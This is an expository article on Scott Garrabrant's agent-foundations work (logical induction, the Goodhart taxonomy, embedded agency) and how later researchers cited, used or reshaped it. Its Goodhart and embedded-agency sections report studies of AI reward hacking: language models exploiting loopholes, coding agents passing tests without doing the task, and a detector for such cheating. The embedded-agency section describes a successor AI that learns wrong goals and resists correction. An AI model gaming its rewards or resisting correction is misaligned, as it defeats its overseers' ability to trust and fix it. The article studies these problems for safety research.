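# Scott Garrabrant's influence on agent foundations: his terms and who took them up

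## Logical induction and the name "Garrabrant inductor", from 2016

Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician known for his work in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason and choose. Researchers in the field hope this account will help make advanced AI safe. Much of their work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Garrabrant worked there until mid-2024, when MIRI's agent foundations team ended.

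Researchers in agent foundations typically take an informal idea, such as reasoning well with too little time, define it exactly, and prove what follows. Garrabrant coined or helped coin several of the field's terms. Logical inductors came first, in 2016, then four kinds of Goodhart effect (ways a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure) and embedded agency (the problem of describing agents that are part of the world they model). Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, two formalisms for dividing up a world, followed from 2020.

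A term can spread without anyone doing much with it, so it helps to grade the uptake as citation, use or extension. In a citation, an author only names the work. In a use, the author's own argument partly relies on the concept. In an extension, the author develops the theory with new theorems or altered definitions.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an onlooker who knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. The input may have come from a coin toss she did not see, whose result she can learn only by observation. Or the program may compute the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, which she could work out by thinking alone but has not had time to. The paper calls this second kind of doubt logical uncertainty.

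Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical truths. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any statement implies every true mathematical statement, so a reasoner who obeys these laws must be at least as sure of every mathematical truth as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Garrabrant and various colleagues had already worked on parts of it. In one paper they proposed a weaker standard of consistency, and in two others they tried to describe how a reasoner should pick up statistical patterns in mathematics.

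The classical defence of the probability laws, the Dutch book argument, is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, this is too harsh on a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can beat her by knowing one logical fact that she does not. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but weaken the bookmaker, so that only betting strategies a computer can work out quickly count against the reasoner.

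### A market in sentences

The construction treats probabilities as prices. Its parts are as follows.

- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. Dₙ stands for everything proved by day n. In the standard example it holds all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with proofs of at most n characters.
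- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists. On day n it gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 0.75 reads as a probability of 75%.
- A *trader* issues an order each day to buy and sell shares at that day's prices. Buying 3 shares at 0.40 and selling 2 shares of something else at 0.30 costs 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.60. The size of an order may depend on the prices so far, but only continuously, without jumps.

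A plausible world on day n is a way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Each plausible world gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader beats, or *exploits*, the market if these values, taken across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. Roughly, the trader can win without limit while risking only a fixed sum.

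A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if some program produces its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

To see how the criterion works, suppose a fast program can write out a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of which will eventually be proved, though perhaps only after a very long time, and suppose the price of φₙ on day n stays at 0.40. A trader buys one share for 0.40 and waits. When the proof arrives, the share is worth 1 and the trader is 0.60 ahead. It then buys a share in that day's sentence and repeats the process. It never holds more than one unproved share, so its net worth never drops below −0.40, and after k proofs it has gained 0.60k, which means it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore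 cannot keep the price at 0.40. The same argument, with a smaller gain per share, rules out 0.90 or 0.99, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach 1.

Waiting matters because a trader that bought a share every day might be right about every sentence and still not count as exploiting the market. If only 10 of its first 100 sentences had proofs by day 100, its position could be worth 10 × 0.60 − 90 × 0.40 = −30 in the least favourable plausible world. With proofs arriving ever more slowly, that value would fall without limit.

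Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Garrabrant and colleagues give the case of two unprovable sentences φ and ψ for which "φ or ψ" has a proof. A trader who buys 10 shares of φ at 0.20 and 10 of ψ at 0.30 has spent 5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, every plausible world makes at least one of the two true, so the holdings are worth at least 10. The trader needs no opinion about which sentence is true, only to notice that the two prices add up to less than 1 when at least one of the sentences must be true.

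### Finding the prices

Nothing so far shows that a logical inductor exists. The difficulty is that the traders' orders depend on today's prices, which must in turn allow for those orders. For example, a sentence χ might state that its own price today is below 0.50. A trader should buy χ if the price is below 0.50, since χ is then true, and sell if the price is 0.50 or more, since χ is then false. If the trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, there is no price at which it does neither. Orders must therefore vary continuously with price, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

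The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct has three subroutines. One of them, MarketMaker, takes a single trader and finds prices that leave it almost nothing to gain. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that if a rule raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, always staying between 0 and 1, some list of prices is left unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, where no profit is possible. Since a computer has to work with fractions, MarketMaker searches by brute force for a close approximation, which lets the trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n and at most a dollar over all days.

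Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a set amount. TradingFirm combines the budgeted versions of all the efficient traders, adding more of them each day, into one trader that would exploit the market if any of them could. Running MarketMaker against TradingFirm gives prices that no efficient trader exploits, which completes the proof that logical inductors exist.

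### What the criterion gives

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and proved that ten more follow. The main argument for the criterion is that one condition implies many properties that people had wanted separately.

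The proofs all work by assuming that the prices lack some good property, then describing a trader who would profit as a result. If the price of a sentence swung between 0.30 and 0.50 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price must converge. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution. Long before that, they track any pattern that a fast program can write out, even when the individual proofs are far out of reach. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy reading Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After verifying enough of them, Hardy has reason to trust the next one before he can check it.

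If no efficient test can distinguish the truth values in a series from random ones that are true 10% of the time, the prices approach 0.10. The inductor also has a form of self-trust. Very roughly, today's value for a sentence, conditional on its price later exceeding 0.95, is at least 0.95. Older systems of this kind tended to run into paradoxes when they assessed themselves, and Garrabrant and colleagues credit the continuity condition with preventing this here.

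Logical inductors lack some desirable properties. They need not become certain in the limit that something holds for every x, even as they see more and more instances of it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved in 2013 that no computable method can guarantee such certainty about true general claims while also keeping an open mind about unproved sentences and meeting a weak consistency requirement. A logical inductor also cannot be steered towards the question that a decision depends on, and its beliefs about impossible suppositions come with no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee is especially awkward for agent foundations, because a deterministic agent weighing its options has to consider what would happen if its own program gave an output that it will not in fact give.

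### An expensive standard

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and its convergence bounds as uncomputable, so nobody can say in general by which day its prices will be good. The criterion itself is also very demanding, so the problem is not just a slow algorithm.

A logical inductor cannot keep giving each sentence of the form "the nth binary digit of π is 1" a probability of one half, as a sensible person with no time to calculate would. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader can too, and it would profit from any price that stayed near one half. From some day onwards, the price on day n must be close to the correct 0 or 1. The result about random-looking digits applies only to digits much further out. Garrabrant and colleagues' worked example uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly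 that no known shortcut lets a trader compute those digits in time.

The demand is perhaps reasonable for π alone, since there has been time to compute the digit by day n. But it applies to every polynomial-time sequence at once, including those that take n¹⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm has to account for every trader, because any trader left out might profit, and it is hard to see how to approximate this with little compute.

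The obvious fix is to guard against fewer traders. The framework works equally well with traders limited to linear time, and stricter limits give what Garrabrant and colleagues call "dumber" inductors with better running times. One could also count only traders with short programs and list the simplest first. That might stop the prices from having to follow arbitrary, complicated sequences, though they would still have to follow the digits of π, which a very short program can compute. The 2016 paper left open the empirical question of whether a restricted version would respect logic in practice. It suggested testing one on a narrow domain, with a set of fast traders and a standard approximation method such as gradient descent.

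### The name, and who took up the idea

"Logical Induction" uses the terms "logical inductor" for the market and "logical induction" for the method. "Garrabrant inductor" and "Garrabrant induction" mean the same things. These names leave out four co-authors, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, who were all at MIRI then. But the author list gives some basis for using Garrabrant's name, because it puts him first and the other four in alphabetical order.

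By February 2024, computer scientists at the University of Warwick were also naming the framework after Garrabrant. In the abstract of *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) refer to "the existing framework of Garrabrant induction" without explaining the name. They study prediction markets for questions that never resolve. An ordinary market needs a payout date, and many mathematical claims offer none. Checking larger and larger finite cases does not help either, because a false claim can hold in every finite range, as "Some number is at least as large as every number" does.

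They call Garrabrant induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, restate its algorithm in their own notation, and then list what they think is wrong with it:

- It ignores the inner structure of sentences with "for all" and "there exists", so it gives no account of how the price of "some x has property P" should relate to the prices of the instances.
- It depends on a chosen formal theory and cannot explain why anyone should trust that theory in the first place.
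- It does not extend readily beyond formal logic.

The complaint about structure is correct, but it is closely related to the gap that Sawin and Demski proved unavoidable, so it is partly a complaint about computability. The point about formal theories seems the most serious for anyone who wants to explain mathematical belief from the ground up. The claim that the method does not extend beyond logic is weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image, and the Warwick authors' reply essentially repeats the complaint about structure.

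Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose treating each share as a move in a game. Whoever holds a share in "some x has property P" may exchange it for a share in "one of these x has it", for any finite list the holder chooses. For a share in "every x has property P", the opponent chooses the list. They accept that traders then no longer have an incentive to bet the price to their true probability. The traders are polynomial-time programs, in line with the 2016 construction and with work by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore count fully as users of the 2016 work, even though they are building a rival to it.

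A smaller use appears in work on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a version in which programs can query an oracle about the behaviour of other programs that use the same oracle. One result concerns calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a probability near 70% should happen. The comparable theorem for logical inductors guarantees only that the average error repeatedly returns to near zero, and it needs an extra condition about feedback to guarantee that the error stays there. Kusum proves that the error does stay there in a setting where each outcome is known before the next prediction. To state the result, the paper borrows a definition from Garrabrant and colleagues of a yes-or-no test softened so that it rises gradually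 from 0 to 1, but the proof uses different methods and does not extend the theory of logical inductors.

Some work on nearly the same question does not cite logical induction. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable function can assign probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic while respecting what is provable. At best, a computation can approach such a function in the limit, with no way of telling how close it has come. They end unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logic as it goes. A logical inductor's daily prices are a computable sequence that improves as it approaches a limit, and that limit is an example of what they prove possible. Their worry about unknown rates of convergence would apply fully to logical inductors. One omission is weak evidence about a whole discipline, though the overlap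 is unusually close.

Logical induction is now also taught to newcomers. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of the field for colleagues who have never worked in it, the mathematician Levine (2026) introduces the idea under game theory. He starts with programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate, by a theorem of mathematical logic, but FairBot's test has only two outcomes, proof or no proof. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may want a degree of confidence before any proof exists, and Levine offers the logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" as a precise way to have one. He states the criterion correctly but doesn't prove anything new about it.

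The bibliography of Levine's survey has 80 entries, and *Logical Induction* is the only one by Garrabrant. The survey has a long section on what an agent is, with definitions of goals, beliefs and causal models. Garrabrant's later work covers the same subject, but Levine draws instead on utility theory, neuroscience and other researchers' causal models.

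## The four kinds of Goodhart effect and their spread into machine learning, from 2017

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know this observation, now called Goodhart's law, in a later wording that Marilyn Strathern popularised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam marks, for instance, track what students know until they have strong enough reasons to cheat.

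Goodhart's law matters in machine learning because developers can rarely write down exactly what they want. Instead, they train a system to score well on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The harder they optimize for the proxy, the more any difference between it and the goal matters.

On 30 December 2017 Garrabrant argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that proxies fail in at least four ways, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim, a policy researcher, then helped him turn the post into a paper, with Manheim as first author. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) credits the four categories to Garrabrant and adds notation, causal diagrams and several subcategories. In MIRI's March 2018 announcement, *New paper*, Garrabrant wrote that Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy".

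Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when someone optimizes the proxy. They admit in a footnote to their paper that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In the **regressional** Goodhart effect, anyone who selects for a high proxy score also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In MIRI's running example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is only 6'3".

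Suppose the goal and the noise are independent, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is their sum. If an option has a proxy score of 3, its expected goal value is 1.5, because the goal and the noise have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average. In general, the goal's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the total variance. If the noise had a variance of 4, that share would be one fifth, and the expected goal value for a score of 3 would be only 0.6.

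Anyone who reads the score as the goal value will be disappointed. But with the original numbers, a score of 4 suggests a goal value of 2, which is better than 1.5, so picking the top scorer is still best.

A later forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that the regressional effect isn't really Goodhart's law. Seven-footers are still better basketball players on average than people who are 6'3". Height was an imperfect measure to begin with, and it gets no worse at the top of the range. The post's author would prefer to reserve "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure brings.

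In **extremal** Goodhart, people observed the proxy's link to the goal under ordinary conditions, which may differ from conditions where the proxy takes an extreme value. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk.

Here the goal can fall as the proxy rises, unlike in the regressional example. Suppose the proxy and the goal each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, but only combinations within a circle of radius 5 are physically possible. At a proxy score of 3, the expected goal value is about 2.4. At 4, the trend predicts 3.2, but no possible option has a goal value above 3. At 5, the only possible goal value is 0. Ordinary data would barely show this, because hardly any ordinary option comes near the edge.

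Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, a simplified model fits the observed range but fails outside it, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument can measure properly.

In an example of **causal** Goodhart, someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up the sport. Practice doesn't make them taller, because height affects skill and not the other way round. The problem arises only when someone intervenes. Picking the skilled players out of a crowd would still produce a tall group.

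The paper widens this category. In one example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. In another, a teacher changes students' grades directly, which breaks the link between grades and learning.

In **adversarial** Goodhart, an agent with a different goal learns which proxy someone is using and arranges for high scores to serve its own ends. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. The paper also includes "cobra effects" in this category, where the reward itself gives people a reason to game the measure. The name comes from a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

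*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* calls this category too broad. It could cover both executives who inflate reported earnings to get bonuses and a trained agent that learned to walk out of bounds because it could be penalized for staying in the room but not for ending the exercise. These cases seem to need different remedies. The post also objects that the adversarial category is about agents while the others are mainly about statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap or that they cover everything. Its author later accepted the mixture as probably the best anyone can do.

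The adversarial category does overlap with the other three. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that an adversary causes harm by producing extremal or causal effects, or by making regressional ones worse. The category is therefore defined more by who causes a failure than by how the failure works. In a reply to the post, Manheim said that the paper had already described this category as less clear than the others. He also pointed to his later paper on systems with several agents, in which he argues that every failure in such systems is also a possible failure of a single agent, with misaligned goals or poor coordination as the cause.

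### A rival classification

Convergence Analysis, a research group, has proposed a different scheme. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, writes up a colleague's idea that all Goodhart problems come from mistakes about cause and effect. The scheme sorts them by what the agent got wrong:

- *Structure*: which things affect which. Drug developers targeted the plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, which may be only a symptom.
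- *Function*: how strongly, or in what way, one thing affects another. Doctors advised parents to keep allergens away from small children, which turned out to make allergies more likely.
- *Randomness*: how chance varies. Planners who underestimate how often extreme accidents happen will prepare too little for them.

A second dimension is whether the agent's model was wrong from the start, went out of date, or failed because of the agent's own action.

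Mateusz fits Garrabrant's categories into this scheme. Causal Goodhart becomes an error of structure, extremal Goodhart an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart one way the world can change after the agent has learned about it. Regressional Goodhart fits less well. Mateusz treats the noise as a direct path from the action to the measurement that bypasses the goal, much as exam coaching can raise marks without adding knowledge. In Garrabrant's model the noise is plain random error, which doesn't require such a path.

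The two schemes also differ on whether full knowledge is enough to avoid the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the causal effect can occur even when a planner understands the system perfectly. Mateusz holds that a planner who knew all the relevant facts could in principle work out the best action. Mateusz seems right that a fully informed planner would foresee the windmills' effect on the wind. But the old relationship between the proxy and the goal would still break down, which is all that Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires.

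### Overoptimization in reinforcement learning

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a language model trains against a learned reward model, a second system that stands in for a "gold standard" score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gold score followed a Goodhart curve, rising at first and then falling, and that the effect was milder with larger reward models and more data.

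The four categories help interpret such a curve. In the regressional example, the expected goal value always rises with the proxy, so the fall must have some cause other than independent bell-curve noise, perhaps an extremal effect.

Karwowski and colleagues only cite the taxonomy as one of the works that elaborated on Goodhart's law. They ran experiments in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. In each one, they drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies increasingly different from it, and trained on each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

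They explain this geometrically. Every policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, corresponds to a point inside a many-sided solid, and every reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. As long as the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, both increase. Eventually the point hits a face of the solid and has to slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward. This closely resembles the circle in the extremal example, where the limits of what is possible also decide the outcome, but the paper never uses the extremal category.

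The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early, which needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart

More recent theory mostly classifies outcomes and not mechanisms. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the taxonomy with useful distinctions but say that it did not fully formalise the problem. They ask what happens to the goal among options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises:

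- *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the expected goal value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the expected goal value falls to its minimum.

The bell-curve case is benign. When the goal varies more than the error, the goal's expected value keeps growing in proportion to the threshold, even if goal and error are correlated. With independent noise, the proportion is the same variance ratio as in the regressional example. However, the correlation between score and goal shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. In the regressional example it is 0.71 across all options, but by Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula it is only about 0.14 among those scoring above 10. Nearly all of these score just above 10, so noise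 accounts for most of the remaining differences between them.

One critic disputes whether the regressional effect belongs under Goodhart's law. It does under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, since the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal collapses. But the critic is right that optimizing the proxy still helps.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example of the strong Goodhart effect. The error has a heavy tail, so extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Pushing up the proxy then mostly selects for large errors. In one version, doubling a high threshold for the proxy cuts the expected goal value to about a quarter.

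Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build a policy argument on these results. They argue that training never satisfies its stated objective exactly, and that the objective never captures exactly what the developer wants. Nobody can measure the tail of the resulting error, so nobody can predict when more optimization will start to do harm. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

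Their claim that the strong case is a plausible default is weak. As they acknowledge, the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and not knowing the tail's shape is no reason to think it heavy. Maier and colleagues cite the four categories only in passing. They rely more on a 2019 paper about learned optimization by Garrabrant, Evan Hubinger and three others, which they cite for the terms "inner misalignment" and "outer misalignment".

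### Citations and changed meanings in 2026

By 2026 many authors were citing the paper just as a reference for Goodhart's law. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, a study where the categories might have been useful. They built 72 simulated settings with written rules, such as airline ticketing and drug patents, and trained language models to score well in them. In the settings based on real regulations, the main model found 61% of the loopholes that authorities had eventually closed, without being told to look for them. New patches often blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. Liu and colleagues don't ask which of these failures were causal, extremal or adversarial.

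*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) lists the Goodhart paper in its bibliography, along with a paper by the five people who wrote *Logical Induction*.

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, names all four categories in one sentence and says that they separate "benign proxy drift from optimization that seeks the gap". The original categories don't make that distinction, and extremal failures can be severe even when nothing is seeking the gap. The paper's main argument includes the regressional idea under the name "overfitting tax". Akhbari warns that the more candidate results a system ranks by an imperfect score, the more likely it is that the winner's score is too high.

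Wang and Huang (2026) make a different two-way division in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their "Goodhart regime" an agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluation measures, while in their "Campbell regime" it makes its work harder to evaluate. The Campbell regime is named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that social indicators attract corruption once people use them to make decisions. Manheim and Garrabrant had already used "Campbell's law" for a subcategory of adversarial Goodhart in which agents exploit a measure but need not make evaluation harder.

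The clearest change of meaning is in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), which gives the four categories new definitions and uses them to sort types of cheating by AI agents on programming tasks. The paper's detector doesn't depend on the categories. It is a small model trained to recognise cheating from records of what the agents wrote and did. It catches about 83% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a large language model read each record. Without the agents' written reasoning, it catches only about 9% of cheating runs.

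| Category | Manheim and Garrabrant | Belenky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | The correlation weakens under optimization pressure |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values lie where the old relationship no longer holds | Past some threshold, more optimization makes the true outcome worse |
| Causal | An intervention changes or bypasses the link between proxy and goal | Proxy and goal share a cause, which optimizing the proxy does not move |
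| Adversarial | An agent with different goals causes the collapse | An optimizer actively exploits the gap |

The causal definition stays fairly close to the original, though it leaves out cases where the goal causes the proxy. The new regressional definition is nearly a statement of Goodhart's law in general. The extremal definition describes a result that several mechanisms could produce. The adversarial definition no longer requires a second party with its own goal.

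As a result, Belenky and colleagues sort some cases poorly. They classify code as extremal when it passes its tests without doing the task, although this looks more like deliberate gaming of the measure. They label any solution causal if it follows the letter of the task but violates its intent, which would cover most cheating.

They say the categories matter because each one calls for a different remedy, so the changed definitions could mislead a developer. In the original regressional model, where the noise follows a bell curve, a developer should still choose the highest-scoring option but expect it to be worse than its score suggests. In Belenky and colleagues' example of a regressional failure, an agent told to "make it fast" writes code that is fast but impossible to maintain, and choosing the fastest version would make that problem worse.

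## Embedded agency, John Wentworth and later research programs, from 2018

In 2018 Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski grouped most of the open questions of agent foundations under the term "embedded agency". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) first appeared as forum posts, in a hand-drawn version and a longer text version. A lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019, and they substantially updated every version in August 2020.

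"Embedded Agency" opens with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the real world and is trying to change it. She is part of that world, smaller than it, and made of the same material.

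Most theories of rational action describe Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives a program ℓ bits long a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). It drops the programs that contradict what it has seen, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest. AIXI is itself uncomputable, though it considers only computable environments. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because the agents stand outside their environment and are larger than it.

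An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant derive four overlapping groups of problems from these properties.

### Four groups of problems

**Decision theory** is straightforward for AIXI because its world turns each possible action into a result, and AIXI can compare the results. Emmy has to judge actions that her own program will not take, a problem that logical inductors leave open.

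Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

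Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes P true. The first half is true because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is true because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), an agent that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

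One remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then, so that it learns what each action does. This often works, but it can mislead an agent that others can predict. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

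Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which prediction also matters. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob will say one half and she will lose only 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, she should do whatever she would have committed to before the draw. This works here, but it requires an earlier self who could foresee every situation.

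**Embedded world-models** covers the problems that arise because a small agent can't foresee everything. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out, and many guarantees about such learners assume that the true world is on the list. Emmy can't store even one complete description of her world, because it would have to include her. If the true world isn't on her list, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever. A model can also change what it describes. Nobody can correctly map the future route of a road if the builders will read the map and deliberately choose a different route. Logical uncertainty, the subject of *Logical Induction*, is also one of these problems.

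**Robust delegation** concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The first agent has to trust a mind it can't fully understand. Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too, because an agent can't consistently trust a reasoning system more powerful than its own. The successor has to learn its goals from an agent that is less intelligent, inconsistent and easily manipulated. If it learns the wrong goals, it has an incentive to resist correction. Demski and Garrabrant discuss Goodhart's law under this heading.

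**Subsystem alignment** is about conflicts inside an agent. An agent that wants to save the world may need money, and may create a subsystem whose only goal is to make money. The subsystem could then suggest plans that look like ordinary business but would destroy the world to make more money. An agent can also create such a subsystem by accident if it searches a large set of programs and picks one that happens to pursue its own goals. Garrabrant co-wrote a 2019 paper on learned optimization that deals with the accidental case.

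### Older names for the same problems

In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the first post of the series, Garrabrant called embedded agency "basically a refactoring of Agent Foundations". He wrote that the problems were mostly the same, but that MIRI had previously presented them as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI. The series arranged them around one central mystery.

One older name was "naturalized induction", for the problem of an agent that must include itself in its model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant list it among the problems of embedded world-models. The word "embedded" also appeared earlier, in Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 paper "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", which proposed several degrees of embedding an agent in the computation that runs its universe. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the universe's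 tape. Demski and Garrabrant cite this work but object that it defines intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer who selects an agent from outside the universe and puts it in, whereas an embedded agent has to work out how to think from the inside.

The grouping and the explanation were the main new things in 2018, and readers valued both. One reviewer under the first post wrote that nothing they had previously read about AI alignment had seemed to be "actually asking the right questions". Another had not understood MIRI's research until then.

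### Wentworth's case for abstraction

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, took up Garrabrant and Demski's list of problems and claimed in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) that the problems "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction". Their influence on him is clearest in this post, where he goes through their four groups in turn and asks what each would require from a theory of abstraction.

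Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to predict some aspects of it. A street map of New York leaves out potholes and building fronts but still gives reliable distances. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from a few summary numbers, such as average energy, without following each particle.

An embedded agent has to do the same, because its model is smaller than its world. For world-models, the task is to find out which questions an agent can answer with a small map and how to translate between maps. For decision theory, the agent needs a map that it can use to answer "what if" questions and on which it can recognise its own choices. An agent that improves itself changes how it makes maps, so it needs to know whether goals written on the old map still make sense on the new one. To keep its subsystems aligned, an agent has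 to recognise other map-makers in the territory.

The hard case is a map that affects what it describes. If Google's traffic map sends everyone down the emptiest road, that road fills up. Wentworth suggested that choosing at random among several routes would work better. He expected a good theory of ordinary maps to supply the rules for self-referential ones, so he wanted to work on abstraction first. He offered this as an intuition rather than a proof, and granted that some problems don't inherently involve abstraction, such as how an agent could make its own code run faster without changing what the code does.

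Demski replied at length under the post. He warned that simplifications which work for ordinary maps may fail once a map describes itself. His larger objection was that Wentworth had in mind a one-shot agent, which takes in information, calculates and acts once, whereas Demski saw agency as a process over time. He argued that an agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows can't hope to get every decision right, but it can improve. His model was logical induction, whose prices become consistent only in the long run. Demski also thought robust delegation was central, while Wentworth had treated it as a harder version of the problem, to tackle later.

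Wentworth accepted that ongoing agency matters but still wanted to start with the one-shot kind. He argued that people worked out what cats want long before they knew about cats' evolution. Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try, and that easy discoveries were more likely in the direction researchers had neglected. He also admitted that his own approach had a weakness, because results about the long run tend not to address finite problems, but the two did not settle the matter.

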